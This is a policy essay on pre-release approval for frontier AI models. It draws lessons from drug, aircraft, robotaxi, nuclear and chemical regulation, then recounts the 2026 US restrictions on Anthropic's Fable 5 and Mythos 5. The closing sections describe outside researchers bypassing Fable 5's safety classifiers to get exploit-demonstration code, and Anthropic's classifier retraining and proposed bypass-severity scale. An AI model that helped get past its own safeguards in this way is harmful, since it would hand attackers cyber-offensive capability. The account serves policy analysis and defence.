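In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to President Trump, said the White House might allow AI models to be released only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The order Trump signed in June did much less. It did not compel companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said the order expressly forbade a new licensing system, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026).

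The product is hard to define, and there is no full list of its dangers. Carpenter and Ezell also point out that tests tend to cover only what people have already imagined. For example, US regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis but did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

They also worry that AI risks cross borders. A dangerous drug mostly harms people in countries that allow it, but a dangerous model can harm people in a country that refused it. Approval therefore protects a country less if others have weaker rules, and developers might move to those countries. The history of drug regulation is mildly encouraging, because Europe once had looser rules than the United States and later tightened them. Detecting unreported projects may also be easier than it looks, because training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies renting it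 out could help.

Carpenter and Ezell think approval for AI could develop through experience, as it did for drugs. When drug regulation began in 1906, regulators could act only against products already on sale. The FDA's later standards developed alongside statistics and the science of clinical trials. For AI, registration and incident reports could produce similar knowledge before a government tries to run a full approval system. But Congress strengthened the drug laws after disasters in 1937 and 1961, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst AI risks might leave no chance to recover and learn. That possibility is a good reason to review models for a few catastrophic dangers now, even with imperfect tests, while the rest of the system develops more slowly.

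*Certified Safe* describes a full scheme based mainly on aircraft certification. It would cover any model whose training needs more than a set amount of computing power. Before training, the developer would need an authorisation covering its security measures and its forecast of the model's capabilities. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment for each one. After training, the regulator would check the results and issue a document stating where and how the developer may deploy the model.

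The scheme has two advantages over deciding at release. It puts security rules in place before there is a model to steal, and it settles which experiments will count before anyone has seen the results, much as the FDA does. But *Certified Safe* acknowledges that developers could still use a model internally without permission, and that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements or a reliable experiment for each. A computing-power threshold may also include safe models or miss dangerous ones.

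### Which product to approve, and what approval reveals

Supporters of FDA-style rules disagree about what a regulator should approve. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) compares general-purpose models with the riskiest class of medical devices. It proposes requiring approval for the models themselves and, in high-risk areas, for the products that other companies build on them. The AI Now Institute takes no position on whether to create a new agency, but thinks the FDA's approach fits finished applications best. A regulator can test whether a program reads X-rays accurately, but not whether a general model is safe and effective for every possible use.

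Whether regulators should review the model or the product built on it depends on the danger. How often an X-ray program misses tumours depends on how hospitals use it, so the regulator should test the finished product. A model that helps someone make a virus is dangerous even if no one builds a medical product on it, so a product review would come too late or never happen. Model approval could cover only a short list of such dangers, leaving ordinary uses to regulators who know each industry.

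Both institutes value approval partly because it produces information. The AI Now Institute cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Since 2007, US law has also required the FDA to publish the analysis behind its approvals, which other companies, doctors and researchers can learn from. If an AI regulator published its reasons too, leaving out details that would help attackers, outsiders could check whether it treated similar models alike.

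The AI Now Institute also wants developers to provide evidence of benefits, which AI policy has mostly neglected. Regulators need this evidence because the break-even formula depends on B as much as on H. But requiring proof of effectiveness for every use would be as impractical as requiring proof of safety for each one. Requiring proof of effectiveness makes more sense for products with a specific purpose, such as an AI tutor that claims to improve exam results.

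An approval agency also needs expert staff and money. The FDA had a budget of $7.2 billion in 2024, partly from fees that companies pay for reviews. These fees pay for enough reviewers, but the AI Now Institute warns that the FDA has to account for its budget to the companies it reviews, which gives them leverage over it. Even a well-funded AI agency might struggle to hire, because nearly 70 percent of people with new doctorates in AI go straight into the private sector (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*).

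### The critics' case

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026) argues that delaying approval causes deaths that nobody counts. It says the FDA approved the beta blocker propranolol three years after Europe did, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. It cites estimates that delays in approving beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year. It also contrasts drugs, which take 10 to 15 years to develop, with AI models, which "often come and go in just 10-15 months".

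The first point is serious and fits the earlier observation that regulators get blamed more for wrong approvals than for wrong refusals. The second comparison is misleading, because the 10 to 15 years run from a drug's discovery and include the company's own research. The FDA's standard review takes about ten months, which would still be far too long for AI. If people use a new model for a year before a better one replaces it, a ten-month review would take away 83 percent of that time, compared with 4 percent for a drug that doctors prescribe for 20 years. A 30-day review would take away about 8 percent. Users would still have the previous model during the review, so they would lose only the improvement.

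Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a review that short. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release, and that passing the tests could later become compulsory. Thirty days is long enough to repeat a set of known tests but probably too short to examine a new kind of danger, so the regulator would still need the power to extend the review when a result worries it.

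Critics also say that approval protects large companies, which can pay for lawyers and survive a delay. There is evidence for this in the drug industry, and the AI Now Institute agrees that the FDA's hurdles have reduced competition there. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic systems, and the Ada Lovelace Institute suggests lighter rules for small companies with fewer users. But neither a company's size nor its number of users is a good guide to the risk of catastrophic misuse, since a single user can cause it. An exemption should depend on what the model can do, and the public could pay for small developers' tests so that the cost does not keep them out.

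Finally, the article argues that requiring approval for a system that produces text could violate the constitutional protection of free speech. The objection would be strongest if officials could refuse a model because of the opinions in its output. A government that wants the requirement to survive in court would do better to limit the review by law to abilities such as breaking into computers.

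## What do aircraft, robotaxi, nuclear and chemical rules show?

An AI agency that could not hire enough experts might let developers do part of their own safety review. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft in the United States, lets manufacturers do this, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows how the arrangement can fail.

### How Boeing employees helped approve a Boeing aircraft

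The FAA certifies each aircraft design, and every aircraft that leaves the factory also needs an airworthiness certificate. The agency lets manufacturers do much of this work, an arrangement known as delegated certification. At Boeing, employees called authorised representatives check designs and test results against FAA rules on the agency's behalf, while Boeing pays their salaries. This gives the FAA the help of engineers who know the aircraft well and lets its own staff concentrate on the most dangerous parts. To do that, the staff need to be told which parts are most dangerous.

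That condition was hard to meet for the 737 MAX, because it was legally a new version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. The review of such a version concentrates on what has changed, and the FAA relied on the manufacturer to identify the significant changes, according to *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021). The MAX's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without the pilots' command. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the wings meet the air.

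Boeing had good commercial reasons to keep attention away from MCAS. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy 191 more, so a simulator requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

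The committee's findings and an inspector general's review summarised in American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020) show that the FAA knew much less than Boeing did.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2012 | A test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic" | Nothing, as far as investigators could find |
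| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because a "new function" might mean more certification work and training | It treated MCAS as a modification and paid it little attention |
| March 2016 | Managers let MCAS move the tail further at low speed, and Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis | Flight-test staff knew, but key certification engineers did not |
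| June 2016 | An authorised representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings after a test flight | The representative did not tell the agency |
| August 2017 | Boeing found that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most of the fleet | It learned of this after the first crash, more than 14 months later |

In March 2016, hours after Boeing redesigned its MCAS software to make it more powerful, the FAA agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

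FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. At least four authorised representatives knew about the simulator test, and Boeing told the committee that it had no obligation to share the result. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, so stricter enforcement of the existing rules would not have been enough. An AI regulator that delegates part of its review would need to require developers to disclose any test result that bears on a serious danger, even if no rule requires the test. It would also have to decide for itself which updates are significant, because a developer could describe a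 much more capable model as a minor update.

### The decision to keep flying

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times. MCAS had also pushed the nose down on the aircraft's previous flight, when a third pilot in the cockpit told the crew which switches would stop it. The captain reported several warnings after landing but did not mention the switches, so the next crew had no record of the fix.

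About a week after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots how to respond but did not name MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that in early December, FAA staff estimated there would be about 15 more crashes and more than 2,900 deaths over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not repair the software. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying because it expected a repair by July 2019.

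This decision is easier to defend than the figure of 15 crashes suggests, because that figure was for a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft over 30 years. Such a fleet would accumulate 144,000 aircraft-years, so the estimate amounts to about one crash every 9,600 aircraft-years. At most about 390 aircraft flew between the two crashes. If an average of 350 had flown until July, they would have accumulated about 200 aircraft-years. At that rate, the chance of a crash before the repair would have been about 2 percent.

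The result depended heavily on the FAA's assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. The same calculation would give a 19 percent chance of a crash if one in ten failed, and about 65 percent if half failed. The committee's staff thought the assumption much too optimistic, given that Boeing's own test pilot had responded too slowly.

If deliveries grew steadily, the MAX fleet had flown about 170 aircraft-years before the first crash, so the observed crash rate was more than 50 times the FAA's estimate. One crash is weak evidence of a rate, and the directive had since told pilots what to do, but a gap that large was also a reason to test the assumption about pilots before relying on it.

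The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that the FAA's guidance for these decisions used only point estimates of risk and did not fully account for their uncertainty. According to The Columbian, the FAA would not discuss the 2018 estimate with the expert panel. A range of 2 to 65 percent would have made it much clearer that the decision depended on how pilots react, which the FAA could have tested in a simulator.

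The FAA said it had used the estimate to validate its directive to pilots (Roll Call, 2019). However, the directive was only temporary, and Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft in the five months after the Lion Air crash. The FAA's head of aviation safety later told the committee that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate. A regulator needs a rule for who must see such an estimate and what level triggers a suspension.

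On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another sensor fault, killing 157 people. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft before the United States did. The FAA completed a second risk assessment on 12 March and grounded the fleet the next day, after checking satellite data on the flight, according to Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* reports that the inspector general later found the agency had waited for more detailed data and had not overruled its own staff.

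The FAA had in effect reversed the burden of proof. Boeing had to show the MAX was safe before selling it, but after two crashes the FAA wanted evidence that they were related before it would stop the flights. The other countries treated two similar crashes of a new aircraft within five months as sufficient. They were right, because a few days on the ground would have done little harm compared with a third crash. The inspector general recommended that the FAA document how it makes such decisions, according to HSToday.

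### The reform and the return of delegation

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and managers may not interfere with these employees' work. The agency must also review a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before delegating decisions about a critical system.

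Boeing settled a federal fraud charge in January 2021 for $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines and victims' families. The criminal fine was $243.6 million, the amount prosecutors calculated Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training. Because Boeing might never have been caught, a fine equal to its savings was too small to deter it alone, and most of the deterrent had to come from the compensation and lost business.

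The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, and took over this final check itself. But in January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts, which FAA inspectors could not see behind the panel. A regulator that tests only the finished AI model could similarly miss faults such as a problem in the training data.

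In September 2025 the FAA began to let Boeing issue certificates again, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternating weeks for some aircraft (FAA, 2025). After eight months, the FAA had found comparable production quality in both sets of weeks, and it allowed Boeing to issue certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026). The FAA had also renewed Boeing's wider delegation for three years in May 2025 (FAA, 2026).

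The alternating weeks were a sensible test, and an AI regulator could similarly let a developer and an outside evaluator take turns running the same safety tests. But Boeing knew the FAA was comparing the results, and both sides knew how to look for the production faults involved. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of whether Boeing's staff would report a hidden danger in a new design. Airways points out that the 2026 decision covers individual aircraft, not the approval of designs, which is the stage that failed to catch the danger in MCAS. The Department of Transportation OIG still lists its recommendation to update the rule on changed products as open.

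### Robotaxis in California

California approves driverless cars in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for deployment to the public. The state's Public Utilities Commission separately decides whether a company may carry passengers for money. In August 2023 the commission allowed Waymo and its rival Cruise, owned by General Motors, to sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) says the city had asked the commission to impose safety requirements before it allowed the expansion.

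The early stages could not have shown that the cars were safer than human drivers. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it was no deadlier than the average American driver. Their figure follows from the same 3/n rule, with a human rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the autumn of 2023, Cruise had driven about 5 million driverless miles. Even with no deaths, that record was compatible with a death rate 55 times the human one.

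On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but ran over her. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour, according to Transport Topics. A human driver who knew she was there would not have done this. The car was programmed to pull over after a crash, which is reasonable in most situations but was terrible with a person trapped underneath.

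Cruise met with the California DMV the next day. According to the DMV's suspension order, the video officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not tell them that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise disputed this and said it had shown the complete video several times, according to The Robot Report.

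A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meeting. Staff had tried to play the full video, but a poor internet connection interrupted it, and they did not describe what was missing. On this account, Cruise hoped that officials would notice the dragging for themselves, and did not doctor the evidence. The regulator was still no better informed than if Cruise had deliberately lied.

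The case also shows the risk of relying on whistleblowers. By the earlier calculation, at least one of 100 employees who knew would almost certainly have told the DMV, but none did before the other agency mentioned it. The calculation assumes that employees act independently, which they don't if each assumes that the company has already told the regulator.

The California DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, with immediate effect and no end date (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise could still test its cars with a safety driver (Hull and Welch, *California suspends Cruise self-driving cars from operating in the state*, 2023), which let it work on a repair without exposing the public to the same risk.

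The California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit on more than one legal ground. It found that Cruise's cars might be unable to respond safely when a crash involved a pedestrian, and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The second finding is useful to an AI regulator because a suspension for misrepresentation does not require officials to settle how dangerous the product is, which may be impossible if the company has the evidence.

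The DMV acted 22 days after one serious injury, while the FAA let the MAX fly for more than four months after its first crash. But the DMV's decision was easier, because San Francisco's residents could take another taxi, whereas airlines around the world had built their schedules around the MAX.

Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the utilities commission, $1.5 million to the federal road-safety agency for incomplete crash reports, and $500,000 in a criminal case in which it admitted to filing a false report. These fines totaled less than Cruise lost in an average day in 2023. The suspension mattered far more because it stopped Cruise from carrying passengers without a driver. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, though it cited growing competition and the time and money the business would need.

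California has since added weaker penalties that regulators can use more readily. Under a 2024 law whose main provisions took effect in July 2026, police can issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Companies must also direct their cars away from an emergency when officials ask. The DMV's April 2025 draft rules included powers to limit a fleet's size, or where, how fast or in what weather it drives, instead of suspending it completely.

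The draft also required at least 50,000 test miles at each stage for ordinary cars. Even with no crashes in that distance, the true crash rate could be as high as one every 17,000 miles. Testing over the minimum distance can reveal common faults, but not whether a car mishandles a rare kind of crash.

### Nuclear plants

A nuclear operator must argue that its plant is safe. In Britain, it must maintain a safety case throughout the plant's life. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires a safety analysis for a similar purpose and checks it against detailed technical rules.

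Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of a reactor accident with probabilistic risk analysis. They start with an event such as a burst pipe and calculate the chance that each safety system then fails. Suppose a pipe bursts once in 100 years and each of two backup pumps fails 1 percent of the time. If the pumps fail independently, the reactor loses cooling once in a million years (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). If a tenth of pump failures have a cause that disables both, such as a flood, it loses cooling about once in 100,000 years. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami disabled nearly all the backup generators at the same time.

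The industry can compare such estimates with experience. The NRC's goal is less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and at least five had suffered severe core damage, about one every 2,900 reactor-years. The comparison is rough, since American regulators would not have accepted the design of the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl, but it shows that low estimates deserve suspicion.

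Probabilistic risk analysis is often more useful for finding a reactor's weak points than for estimating its overall risk. An expert panel concluded in 1978 that the first large US study, led by Norman Rasmussen, had understated its uncertainty. But the study had identified small leaks and operator error as major dangers, and both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island the following year. AI developers could similarly diagram how their safeguards might fail, to find those that depend on the same classifier, even if nobody can estimate how often it will fail.

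The NRC also stations inspectors at nuclear plants. They work there every day, the government pays them, and they normally may not stay at one plant for more than seven years, to keep them from growing too close to its staff. AI regulators could apply all three rules to evaluators who work inside a developer. Resident inspectors still miss things. In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after a tip that operators were sleeping in the control room.

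The NRC also lets an operator alter its plant without permission if the change meets a list of conditions. For example, the change must not raise the likelihood of an accident more than minimally or make a new type of accident possible. If the change fails any condition, the operator needs a licence amendment. The operator keeps written reasons for its decision, which inspectors can check. An AI regulator could use a similar list for model updates, as long as it did not rely only on the developer's description of them.

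Critics say nuclear licensing became far too slow. NuScale applied for approval of a small reactor design at the end of 2016 and did not receive final certification until 2023. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges companies by the hour for its reviewers' time, so long reviews are expensive even when they end in approval. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to decide on new reactors within 18 months.

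Delay can do serious harm. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in 2007 that air pollution from coal power in Europe caused about 24.5 deaths per terawatt-hour. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so each year of delay could lead to nearly 200 deaths if coal fills the gap. With gas, at 2.8 deaths per terawatt-hour, the figure would be about 22. Licensing is only one reason reactors arrive late, as construction and financing problems have also delayed them. But a nuclear regulator that counts only accidents will ignore these deaths, and an AI regulator could similarly ignore the benefits lost by delaying a model.

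### Chemicals

Chemical rules offer the clearest comparison for deciding who should produce missing evidence. Under the European Union's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it by submitting safety data before selling it, a principle known as "no data, no market". Larger quantities require more data, and companies that sell the same substance must share animal test results.

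The United States started from the opposite position. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, about 62,000 chemicals already in use could stay on sale without new tests. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could require tests only after finding that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that people were exposed to large amounts of it. Critics called this a catch-22, because the agency needed evidence of danger before it could require the tests that would provide it. In more than 30 years, the EPA required tests for only about 200 of those chemicals.

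Restrictions were even harder to impose. The EPA banned most uses of asbestos in 1989, after ten years of work, but a federal court overturned most of the ban two years later because the agency had not shown that the ban was the least burdensome way to control the risk. The EPA therefore had little hope of banning chemicals with weaker evidence against them than asbestos, a known cause of cancer.

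Congress reformed the law in 2016. The EPA can now order tests without first finding a risk, and it must decide whether a new chemical is likely to be safe before a company can sell it. It also has to evaluate older chemicals. These duties require enough reviewers, and the agency has struggled with the extra work. The Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that the EPA had finished less than 10 percent of its new chemical reviews within the 90-day deadline.

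REACH has produced far more data, but the quality varies. Companies write their own registrations, and the European Chemicals Agency examines only a fraction of them in detail. In 2018 it found important safety information missing from about three-quarters of the registrations it checked. It tends to choose files that look doubtful, so the overall rate was probably lower. Still, companies had entered the market with incomplete files, and the agency found many of the gaps only years later. Under a "no data, no market" rule, someone therefore needs to check the data before the sale, at least for the most dangerous products.

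The old US approach would be the worst of these designs to copy for AI. A regulator that had to prove a model dangerous before it could demand a test would depend on whatever the developer chose to publish. A rule like the one in REACH would require a basic set of tests for every frontier model and further tests as the model's capabilities grow, rather than its sales.

### What AI can borrow

All of these regimes rely on kinds of evidence that frontier AI lacks. Aircraft engineers have decades of accident investigations, and nuclear engineers work with designs that change slowly and parts whose failure rates they can measure. Robotaxi regulators can compare the vehicles' crash rate per mile with that of human drivers. A chemical's structure stays the same, so a toxicity test from ten years ago is still useful. An AI regulator can immediately copy the duties to disclose, inspect and report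 changes, but it cannot yet copy the numerical standards with the same confidence.

| Regime | Who bears the burden before sale? | Who runs the tests? | What happens when the product changes? | How does permission end? | What does AI lack? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drugs (US) | The company | The company, under a plan the FDA reviews | Major changes need approval | The FDA builds a case, or the company withdraws the drug | Long experience of typical harms and agreed trial methods |
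| Aircraft (US) | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, whose staff also check compliance for the FAA | The review concentrates on the changes | The FAA grounds the fleet | Long accident records and agreed models of failure |
| Robotaxis (California) | The company | The company, on public roads | Major changes need a new or amended permit | The DMV can suspend permits immediately | A simple comparison with human performance |
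| Nuclear plants (US) | The operator | The operator and its suppliers, with NRC inspectors on site | Small changes need a written check, larger ones an amendment | The NRC can order a shutdown | Stable designs and parts with known failure rates |
| Chemicals (EU) | The company | The company or a laboratory it hires | The company must update its registration, and a new substance needs its own | Regulators restrict the substance or revoke its registration | A product that stays the same and standard toxicity tests |

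## What happened when the US government restricted AI models in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, the US government restricted frontier models from two companies without any law written for that purpose. It relied on requests, and used export controls when, according to officials, one developer refused. Companies that make drugs or aircraft, by contrast, know which law their regulator will apply before they finish a product.

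### Mythos and the June order

In early April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company withheld it from the public and shared it with selected organisations for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing. Later that month, it planned to add about 70 organisations, for a total of roughly 120. The White House told Anthropic it opposed the plan because of worries about security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) adds that the two sides had only recently begun to repair relations after Anthropic refused to give the military unconditional use of its software.

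Officials were also drafting an executive order. Under a May draft, developers could volunteer their models up to 90 days before wider release (Gizmodo, *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*). Trump called off the signing at the last minute, reportedly after several prominent technology executives objected (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026).

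On 2 June he signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409, which the government published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its section on frontier models has three main parts:

- Officials develop a classified test of hacking skill and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.
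- Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
- Developers and officials choose together which partners get early access, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order does not forbid a licensing system, although David Sacks described it that way. That section merely provides no authority for mandatory licensing, and the order leaves government departments' existing legal powers unchanged. It also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. The Commerce Department could therefore still require a licence under export law, and did so ten days later.

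### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released its next model on 9 June in two forms. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on sale to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

Senior officials then held a series of tense calls with Anthropic. Sacks said the government had warned the company about the bypass, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. A White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. In its *Statement on the US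 government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the dispute a misunderstanding and said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He told the company that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

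US export law can treat giving a foreigner access to technology as an export even when that person is in the United States, so the restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

Six days later, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, questioned the legal basis in a *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), published by the office of Rep. Liccardo. They understood that Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which the department sends to notify a particular company that it needs a licence. They asked whether the department had followed the public notice process for controlling an emerging technology, and what evidence it had that foreign military intelligence might use the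 models. Some export-control experts argued that the government had no authority to impose the ban, according to eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* (2026).

### How access came back

Fortune (2026) reported that officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it addressed the government's security concerns. On 26 June, Lutnick let listed organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. He wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both models, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off.

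Access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners could use it, so the government's agreement mattered even without a licence requirement.

The government handled OpenAI's next model differently, acting before its release. OpenAI had planned a wide public launch of GPT-5.6, a family of three models led by Sol. At the administration's request, it began on 26 June with a small group of partners instead. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had told the government which partners were taking part. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials also approved access customer by customer.

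About 20 partners had access to the model during this period, according to Quartz (2026). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated it, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Sam Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

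### What the bypass showed

With Amazon's technique, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight other models it tried could produce the same demonstration. The eight included Anthropic's own small model, Haiku 4.5, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

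If Anthropic tested fairly, the reported output gave attackers almost nothing new. The comparison is weaker evidence about what else the bypass might have let users do. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic says can find and exploit flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only the safeguards keep the public from using that skill, so officials had good reason to worry about a way around them, even if it had produced only harmless results so far.

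Anthropic replied that it had set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so a user could get past some of the blocking without reaching anything dangerous. It said all the reported bypasses were of this kind. Nobody had found a "universal" bypass, which opens up a whole class of harmful behaviour, although the company expected that someone eventually would.

An example with invented numbers shows how both sides could read the same report differently. Suppose that, before the report, there was a 5 percent chance that Fable 5 had a serious weakness attackers could find. If it did, there was a 90 percent chance that somebody would report a minor bypass within days. Anthropic regards minor bypasses as normal, so it might say there was a 60 percent chance of such a report even if the safeguards were sound. After the report, the chance of a serious weakness is then

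(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 7%

An official who expected sound safeguards to fail rarely might use 10 percent in place of 60, which gives about 32 percent.

Suppose also that a serious weakness would carry a 2 percent chance of a $100 billion attack during the 19 days, and that users lost $20 million for each day without the model, or $380 million in total. Suspension would be a mistake on Anthropic's estimate, because it would prevent an average of about $150 million in damage, less than users lost. On the official's estimate, it would prevent an average of about $640 million and be the right decision.

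The disagreement was therefore partly about how often good safeguards let minor things through, which testers can measure. Anthropic said that the US government, the UK's AISI and private organisations helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, and that all the teams spent thousands of hours on this in total. Before writing to the company, officials could have asked those testers how unusual Amazon's finding was.

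Officials may also have had evidence that the public has not seen. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that they were also worried that a Chinese organisation had gained access to Mythos, though it was unclear which one or how. This would explain why the restriction covered Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards, and why Lutnick used export controls. But a better classifier on Fable 5 would not address a leak from a Glasswing partner, so the conditions for lifting the controls should have been different.

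### What changed before the government agreed

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic says the model may provide information in the remaining cases, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. This second claim matters more, because a persistent attacker can keep trying until one attempt gets through. The new classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

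According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the department that issued the order, so if Anthropic reported its view correctly, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick restricted the model. They may have needed the two weeks to reach that view, which would support a short pause but not an open-ended order.

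Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It promised to assign staff to work with official testers, provide computing power for government tests, and quickly notify officials of significant bypasses of safeguards. Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentions a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" without elaborating. The public therefore cannot tell whether the promises were conditions for lifting the restrictions, or what would happen if Anthropic broke them.

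The company is also drafting a common scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on added ability. An agreed scale would have given both sides something specific to argue about on 12 June, but the developers would be writing the standard by which officials judge them.

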